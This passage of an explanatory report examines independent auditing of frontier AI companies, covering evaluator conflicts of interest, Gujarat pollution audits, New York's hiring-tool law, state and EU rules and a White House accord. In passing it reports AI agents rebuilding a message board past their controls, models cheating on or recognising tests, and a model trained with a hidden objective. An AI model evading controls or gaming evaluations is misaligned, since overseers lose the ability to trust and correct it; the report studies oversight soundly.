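The last claim deserves the most attention because the second and third depend on it. The first depends on it less, since Apollo can examine the training data and rewards without trusting anything the model writes. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims. The four-month pilot was announced in mid-November, so the full results are unlikely before March 2027.

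The rules on interviews may limit what Apollo learns about internal use. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to report a problem that managers are ignoring would probably still keep quiet, because the managers could learn who had come forward.

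Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. The rule is reasonable in purpose, since an employee speaking informally may be wrong or out of date. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse, but readers still won't know what the employee said.

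### Friends at the next desk

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all. He said an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can get no more done than one with no documents at all. But he warned that embedded auditors who get a desk and join the staff for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

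The two warnings conflict, because an evaluator who spends longer with the staff will learn more but will probably also come to see things as the staff do. Rotating the evaluators would help, as would having someone who has never worked on site write the conclusions. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These can deal with an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company, but they don't address the bias that comes from liking the staff.

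Amodei cited banking as a precedent because some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. But after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He found that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. METR, which has only an agreement with Anthropic, lacks the legal authority those supervisors had.

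In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges considers valuable enough to compromise it. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time.

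The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator, while METR can't make Anthropic act on a finding or continue its access after a bad one. The point about size is also hard to answer for now. METR has six people at Anthropic, about a sixth of its staff, and it also has work to do at OpenAI. Gyges goes too far in calling Amodei's comparison with bank regulators a malicious lie. An executive can overrate a weak check without meaning to deceive anyone, and Amodei asked for the same arrangement at every company.

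METR's published record does not show whether it is too close to Anthropic. METR has criticised the company's survey, its methodology and its judgement about the early-warning threshold, which a captured reviewer might have let pass. But in its reviews of May, October and November 2026, it agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. It could have agreed because Anthropic's models were low-risk, or because it was willing to correct details but not to challenge the company on the most important question. How METR acts when it thinks a risk is high and Anthropic doesn't will be a better test of its independence.

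### Trusting evaluators with secrets

Companies also take a security risk when they let evaluators in, because every organisation that holds their secrets is another target for thieves. METR had two notable security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. Later, attackers who may have been the same people systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

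In the same year, METR was handling confidential information from four leading AI companies, and a non-profit of its size is an easier target than any of them. Neither incident shows that METR is careless, and the stolen key was for models anyone can pay to use. But if thieves stole a model's weights from an evaluator, the evaluation would have caused the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

The need to protect weights and code is a good reason to make evaluators work on company premises with company equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It is a weaker reason to redact reports, because a company can keep its weights and code on its own machines and still let evaluators publish their findings. When evaluators work on company computers, though, the company may be able to see which files they open, and so learn what they suspect before they are ready to ask about it.

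## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports how changing who assigned, paid and checked pollution auditors affected the audits and the pollution.

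### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory in the study normally hired a private firm, whose staff came three times a year to sample its waste water and chimney gases. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But a factory could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

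The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them came under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not pick another.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor.
- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
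- Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's.

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Late that year, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 93% of airborne particle readings as within the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

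| Particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

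The factories also polluted less under the new system. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% cut. This result is less secure than the one on false reports. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for much of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves the estimate, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the way the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half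 times the limit.

### How much of this was due to payment

The experiment can't isolate the effect of payment, because every factory in the new system received all the changes at once. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor can accept a higher fee and still invent the readings. If factories can still choose their auditor, one known for leniency keeps getting work even when someone re-checks a few results. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling.

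When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation under the new system but not under the old one. The bonus probably caused the rise, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so another change at the same time could explain it.

Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random and factories pay a fixed fee. The experiment did not test this version, in which factories are paying again. If it works, companies can safely pay their auditors as long as they can't choose or dismiss them.

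### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that the same audit firms reported differently under different rules, so changing auditors' incentives may matter more than replacing the auditors. The 80% figure doesn't apply to AI, because Gujarat's auditors were fabricating numbers and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do that. The concern is that AI evaluators accept a narrow scope or soften their wording, which is harder to count.

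Random assignment also needs a large supply of auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year, and more volunteered for the new system than it could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people at specialist non-profits and government institutes worked full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. These organisations also specialise, so a random draw could send experts on biological weapons to examine a model for deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which seems right for AI.

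Re-checking an AI audit is also harder than re-checking a chimney's emissions, because emissions can be measured, while "the risk is low" is a judgement. A second team could still check much of the evidence behind that judgement by rerunning a test or regrading a sample of transcripts, without repeating the whole audit. If each result has a 20% chance of being re-checked, an auditor who fudges ten results has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one of them re-checked. This deters auditors from misreporting what they examined, but not from leaving out questions they would rather not ask.

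The largest difference between Gujarat's factory audits and AI evaluations is access. Factories in Gujarat that submitted no audit risked closure, although about 30% submitted none. AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to let an evaluator in. Even if a central pool paid AI evaluators, they would still depend on the companies for access.

### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR relies mainly on donations from foundations and individuals, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no payment for its evaluations and no donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Its rule on employee donations used to be looser. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an older post by METR's founder, describes a policy that excluded only senior decision-makers at these companies and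 kept donations from other employees below half of METR's funding.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models. OpenAI, for example, gave it credits for the Hugging Face inquiry. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* pointed out that OpenAI could stop providing them. METR could replace some of the credits with donors' money, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model.

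Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that the field should model itself on established industries. Apollo doesn't accept fees that depend on its results, and it doesn't take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but they don't remove an evaluator's hope of being hired again, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

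Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, publishes a list of its clients, though it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. The list shows that OpenAI commissioned work on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which Epoch AI also scores OpenAI's models. Readers can take that into account when they see the scores.

Governments can fund testing without the companies' money. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, making it larger than METR and Apollo combined. But a government evaluator has to worry about political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

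Insurers have a better reason to want the truth, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents from AIUC, the AI Underwriting Company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' institute, AICPA. It pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's security controls, and includes new technical tests every quarter. Desai considers the offering promising, but runs a firm that sells AI assurance.

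Insurance addresses only some AI risks, because insurers care about the losses they cover. Brundage and colleagues expect it to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI, not with the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. They accept this limit even though two of their co-authors work for AIUC, which would benefit from a broader role for insurance. A certifier also has the same conflict of interest as a developer-paid auditor if the developer chooses and pays it to impress customers.

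### Spouses, former colleagues and shared donors

An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still have personal ties to its staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in September, reported that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

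METR said that it refuses company money and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to testing their models.

The reply about timing is relevant but incomplete, because under a strict conflict-of-interest rule, it would also matter when talks about the board seat began. Under the accountants' rules that Gyges invokes, having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict. Still, the investigators' report was deeply embarrassing for OpenAI, so there is no obvious sign that the marriage softened it. The reply about expertise justifies hiring former employees, but not letting them lead an audit of the company they have just left.

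Evaluators' ties to AI companies and to effective altruism are likely to bias them in opposite directions. An evaluator with a friend at Anthropic has a reason to go easy on the company, while one funded by a donor who fears that AI will kill everyone has a reason to find danger. Donors can also influence which questions evaluators ask. For example, an evaluator may test fairly whether a model could escape human control but never examine what it tells a thirteen-year-old about dieting.

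*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the broadest version of the complaint. Many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members relied on effective altruist money as they grew, and the same people have roles at several of them. Page Hedley, who runs one member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims", and so is hardly a neutral critic, but anyone can check these connections. They don't show which way a person will lean, since someone who has left a company may well judge it more harshly than a stranger would.

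### Four remedies, and what each would cost

Brundage and colleagues want the field to move away from having companies pay their own auditors. They list several alternatives, including a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payment by insurers or business customers. In January 2026 they recommended none of these alternatives because there was little evidence, but they called for progress by the end of the year.

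A pooled fund needn't be expensive. At an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 for a limited audit, $10 million would pay for between 16 and 33. Deciding who would run the fund is harder. If an industry body ran it, the companies would be choosing their auditors collectively, and if a government did, the auditors would face political pressure. Developers would also object to giving a randomly assigned team access to their most secret work, and they could refuse unless the law required them to agree.

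The easiest remedy is for auditors to disclose their financial ties and contract terms. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and a reader who learns of one often has no other audit to turn to. The rules also have to cover the right conflicts. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that the Forum's AEF-1 standard omits recent jobs at the company, pending job offers and donors' stakes in AI companies. The standard also has weak rules on family and friends and can't deal with an evaluator's hope of future access.

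Other industries often treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor needs at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. Brundage and colleagues recognise that there may not be enough leading AI developers for this. An auditor could take on clients elsewhere in the industry, or the limit could be higher.

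Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor, in either direction. They would also keep the people who know the systems best out of a field that is already short of staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. That seems a fair compromise, provided the lead auditor actually directs the work.

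The most ambitious remedy is a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that organization in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to set standards for financial auditors, inspect their work and punish them. An AI version could take away an auditor's accreditation. It would probably need a new law, and it could come under the control of the industry or a government. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that several governments appoint its board, with many members from outside both AI and auditing.

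The American reform also left companies paying their own auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it. The Indian state of Gujarat required regular changes, and its regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, yet false reports were common until someone started repeating the auditors' measurements. An overseer for AI would need to recheck a sample of audits in the same way, so companies would have to let a second group of outsiders see their confidential information.

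## Audits required by law or promised by pledge

In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require independent audits of commercial AI products. Its Local Law 144 applies to *automated employment decision tools*, such as software that scores CVs. Newer rules in Europe, California and New York State concern the most capable AI models. In September 2026 six American companies also promised President Trump to bring in outside auditors. So far researchers have measured compliance only with the New York City law.

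### New York City's hiring law

Employers in New York City may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices, according to the *DCWP AEDT FAQ* from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias by race and sex every year. The employer must post the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

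The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects and compares it with the share for the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 400 people apply for jobs at an invented company:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
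|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

The tool selected 47.5% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.84 for women. The figures by race happen to be the same. The ratio of 0.70 for black women appears only when the auditor combines race and sex, as the law requires. Buolamwini and Gebru had found the same pattern in face classifiers.

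Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that a hiring method needs a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.70 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The audit also doesn't cover age or disability. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because one person can change a small group's rate a lot. In a group of 19, one more selection adds over five percentage points. Most employers rent their tools from a vendor, so the auditor they hire usually can't examine the software or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect.

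### What a missing audit means

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to shops or warehouses.

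Nobody can tell whether 95% of employers were breaking the law, because each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that judgment. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies can therefore rent the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

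Wright and colleagues call this problem *null compliance*. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers the law actually covered. The share that complied by posting an audit would be 90% if the law covered 20 of them, but 6% if it covered 300.

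The audits that employers did post looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining makes legal sense, because a rejected applicant could use a published ratio of 0.70 as evidence in court. The city's penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most about $550,000 a year for one violation a day, and a discrimination case can cost much more. So the published audits probably make the tools in use look better than they are.

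Enforcement depended on complaints, and job seekers who didn't know the software existed could hardly complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and found faults in how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

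The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections would help, but the city could also fix the underlying problem fairly cheaply by requiring every large employer to file a yearly statement of whether it uses such a tool, and why or why not, and by publishing the statements in one place. Failing to file would then be a violation, and inspectors could check whether the filed statements were true.

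### Three sets of rules for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act place duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. The EU provides for outside evaluation only through a code of practice, a detailed set of commitments that companies can sign to show they comply with the Act.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
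|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who must be assessed | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | No one, but the main duties fall on developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California |
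| By whom | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The company decides whether to use outsiders, and must describe its approach | As in California |
| Against what | Limits on risk that the company sets and reports to the EU's AI Office | The company's own published safety framework | As in California |
| Outsiders' access | "Adequate", which can include the model's internals and a version with fewer safeguards | None guaranteed | None guaranteed |
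| After a bad result | The company must reduce the risk before going ahead; regulators can restrict or withdraw the model and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No automatic bar on release; up to $1 million per violation for breaking the framework or misleading the public | No automatic bar on release; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

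The AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, but allows developers to use only their own staff. A company that signs the code must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, and must give the AI Office their reports or explain why there are none.

The first exception covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. Companies therefore don't have to repeat a full evaluation for every minor update. But the developer itself judges whether a model is safe enough to qualify, much as a New York employer decides whether its hiring tool is covered. The EU's version is better because the developer has to justify its decision to a regulator, which creates a record of any skipped evaluation.

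The other exception applies when a company searches early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few specialists are available, companies could use this exception often and in good faith. The exception would be easier to judge if the AI Office published how often companies used it.

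Under the code, companies must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model after its release, and may not retaliate against those who test it or publish findings in good faith. This ban on retaliation is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects only evaluators who meet its conditions, such as following the company's policy on disclosing flaws.

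A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Whether or not a company has signed, the European Commission can evaluate its model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. An outside evaluator working under contract has no comparable power. The Commission can use this power if a company's documents aren't enough to determine whether it has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk.

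California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers hire an independent auditor every year. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires disclosure instead. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to assess them. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. When large developers release a new model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved.

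A developer could probably satisfy this by describing very little outside testing. It could not lawfully announce a thorough outside evaluation and then skip it, because the state can punish a company that breaks its own framework. SB 53 also requires the company to send the state's emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The Hugging Face attack shows why covering unreleased models is useful, but the company still writes the summaries itself.

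New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the final text drops the ban and largely follows California's law. It adds an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to enter a company or inspect anything.

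### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires an outside audit of a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act, which was still before Congress in August 2026, would license "Independent Verification Organizations", bodies of technical experts outside the companies, to judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. That is a stronger test than California's, which a company can pass by following a weak framework. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*.

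Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, and Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argue that the bill would create a market for verification and help experts build careers outside the companies. They also expect insurers to use the results. They don't explain what access a verifier would have or what would happen to a company that failed verification. If developers can choose their verifier from competing licensed firms, they will have the same reason to pick a lenient one as Gujarat's factories had.

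In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced systems and could demand a model's weights, code and training data. A company that released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would solve the problem of access and prevent developers from choosing their evaluator, but it would also give one government department a great deal of power over AI companies.

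*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two other plans from June 2026: a federal framework that OpenAI proposed on 2 June, and a draft Great American AI Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Also on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

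The government kept its framework for these reviews confidential. In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The rules of the process need not be secret, even if some test details should be. Without those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a company took part or what a review covered.

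### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX). "Super intelligence" is his administration's official term for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

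Each company promised four layers of checks, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
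3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The external auditor would therefore examine whether the company's controls work as the company intends. A working audit of this kind might have caught OpenAI's agents rebuilding their message board in July. But controls can work as intended and still be too weak, and the accord doesn't ask the auditor to judge whether they are strong enough. It also doesn't require the company to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the company's own board.

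The companies first set dates on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from the White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independent, and when the audit must finish |
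| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which "critical areas" the controls must cover |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | When the controls themselves must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

Awkwardly, companies have to hire an auditor a month before they need to have the standards the auditor will use. This could help a company if a good auditor points out that a proposed standard is too vague to check. But an auditor that helps write the standards would then be judging its own work.

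The accord's deadline may change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, because outside evaluators already work inside both companies and the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. It could change more at a company with no such arrangement. Meta, for example, declined to sign the EU code, which would have committed it to an external check, but has now promised one.

Faisal reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that communication with the task force will now run through the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body. This may be efficient, but it could make it harder for officials to see which company is lagging. The task force had at least told companies in October to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

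### Whether a voluntary promise is enough

The most specific criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then certify them, or agree to a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Two companies could keep the promise with audits of very different quality. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN adds that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers would gain from rules that favour established firms, but Gujarat's $200 audits show that the danger is real.

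The accord also has no penalty for a missed deadline or a failed audit. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that deceives its customers by breaking a public promise. But it would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to hire an "independent" auditor, because nobody has defined the word. A company can also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when an auditor is about to report something serious. Freedman and Hadfield note that the public learned about the summer's hacking incidents because the companies chose to disclose them.

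On the day of the signing, Vice President JD Vance said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). There is a reasonable case for this, since methods for auditing AI are immature. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating that a legal limit based on such a figure would be nearly meaningless. Legislators would also find it hard to keep a compulsory test up to date, because models increasingly recognise tests.

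Voluntary rules can also take effect sooner than laws. The companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while New York City took 19 months to begin enforcing Local Law 144 after enacting it in December 2021. If the first audits show which methods work, Congress could write a better law, and the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks already treated it as a success.

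But lawmakers can define independence even while testing methods are too immature to write a particular test into law. Financial auditors have had rules on conflicts of interest for decades, and a company can publish its auditor's name, fee and scope without knowing how to detect a deceptive model. Local Law 144 is useful evidence that immature methods are not the only obstacle. The auditor only has to divide one percentage by another, yet the law produced few audits and no reliable compliance rate, because employers decided whether it applied to them and the city rarely checked.

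## How developers' priorities shape safety research

Auditors can't test a model for deception until someone has worked out how, and AI companies employ or fund many of the people who do that work. *Developer-aligned research* is safety research, by a developer's own staff or by outsiders, on questions whose answers AI developers want and would use. Examples include training methods that make models follow instructions, filters that block requests for help with weapons, and interpretability tools, which help people understand what a model is computing. This research can make products safer, and companies have obvious reasons to fund it.

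A company has less reason to find out what share of its users its chatbot harms, whether it has broken its own safety commitments, or whether a rival's product is safer. Bad results could be used against it in a lawsuit or a competitor's advertising. But some embarrassing research is also useful to the company. For example, research showing that its chatbot flatters users helps engineers see what to fix.

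### What three companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine kinds of work on developing AI safely. They added two kinds that outsiders had explored but on which they found no company papers. The 80 papers date from January 2022 to July 2024. The last column summarizes their view of what a company stands to gain or lose.

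| Kind of research | Papers | What it offers a company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Much more helpful chatbots that offend fewer people |
| Interpretability | 19 | Easier hiring, readiness for rules on explaining decisions, better model design |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures, and sales in higher-stakes fields |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Credible safety claims, and influence over the tests that regulators adopt |
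| Power-seeking by models | 3 | Little; limits on it could make agents less useful |
| Honesty of models | 3 | More reliable products, though some methods are still very theoretical |
| New, inherently safer designs | 2 | Little for years |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Help in complying with privacy law |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 | Possible alarm, regulation and legal liability |
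| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Agents that cooperate well, but nobody clear to blame for failures |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | A way to use such models, but awkward publicity |

The four largest categories account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%, because developers favor safety research that also improves their products. Training a model on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots far more useful. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model to study it does not get a better product, and it creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which could count against it in court.

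These counts leave out unpublished work. Companies may keep research on robustness secret because it could help attackers, so they have probably done more of it than the ten papers counted. The count for interacting systems is zero partly because the search missed relevant DeepMind papers due to their titles or first authors. Delaney and colleagues also excluded risks from already deployed systems, so their counts can't show whether companies neglect those risks.

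They expected companies to take up research on control if outsiders showed that it was promising. Consistent with this, Anthropic and OpenAI were letting outsiders attack the systems that monitor the companies' agents by 2026. They also expected research on models built to misbehave to stay unattractive to companies, but noted that Anthropic had pioneered this work and might continue it anyway. Anthropic did continue, and one result was the model with a hidden objective that four teams audited in 2025.

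### Research on products in use

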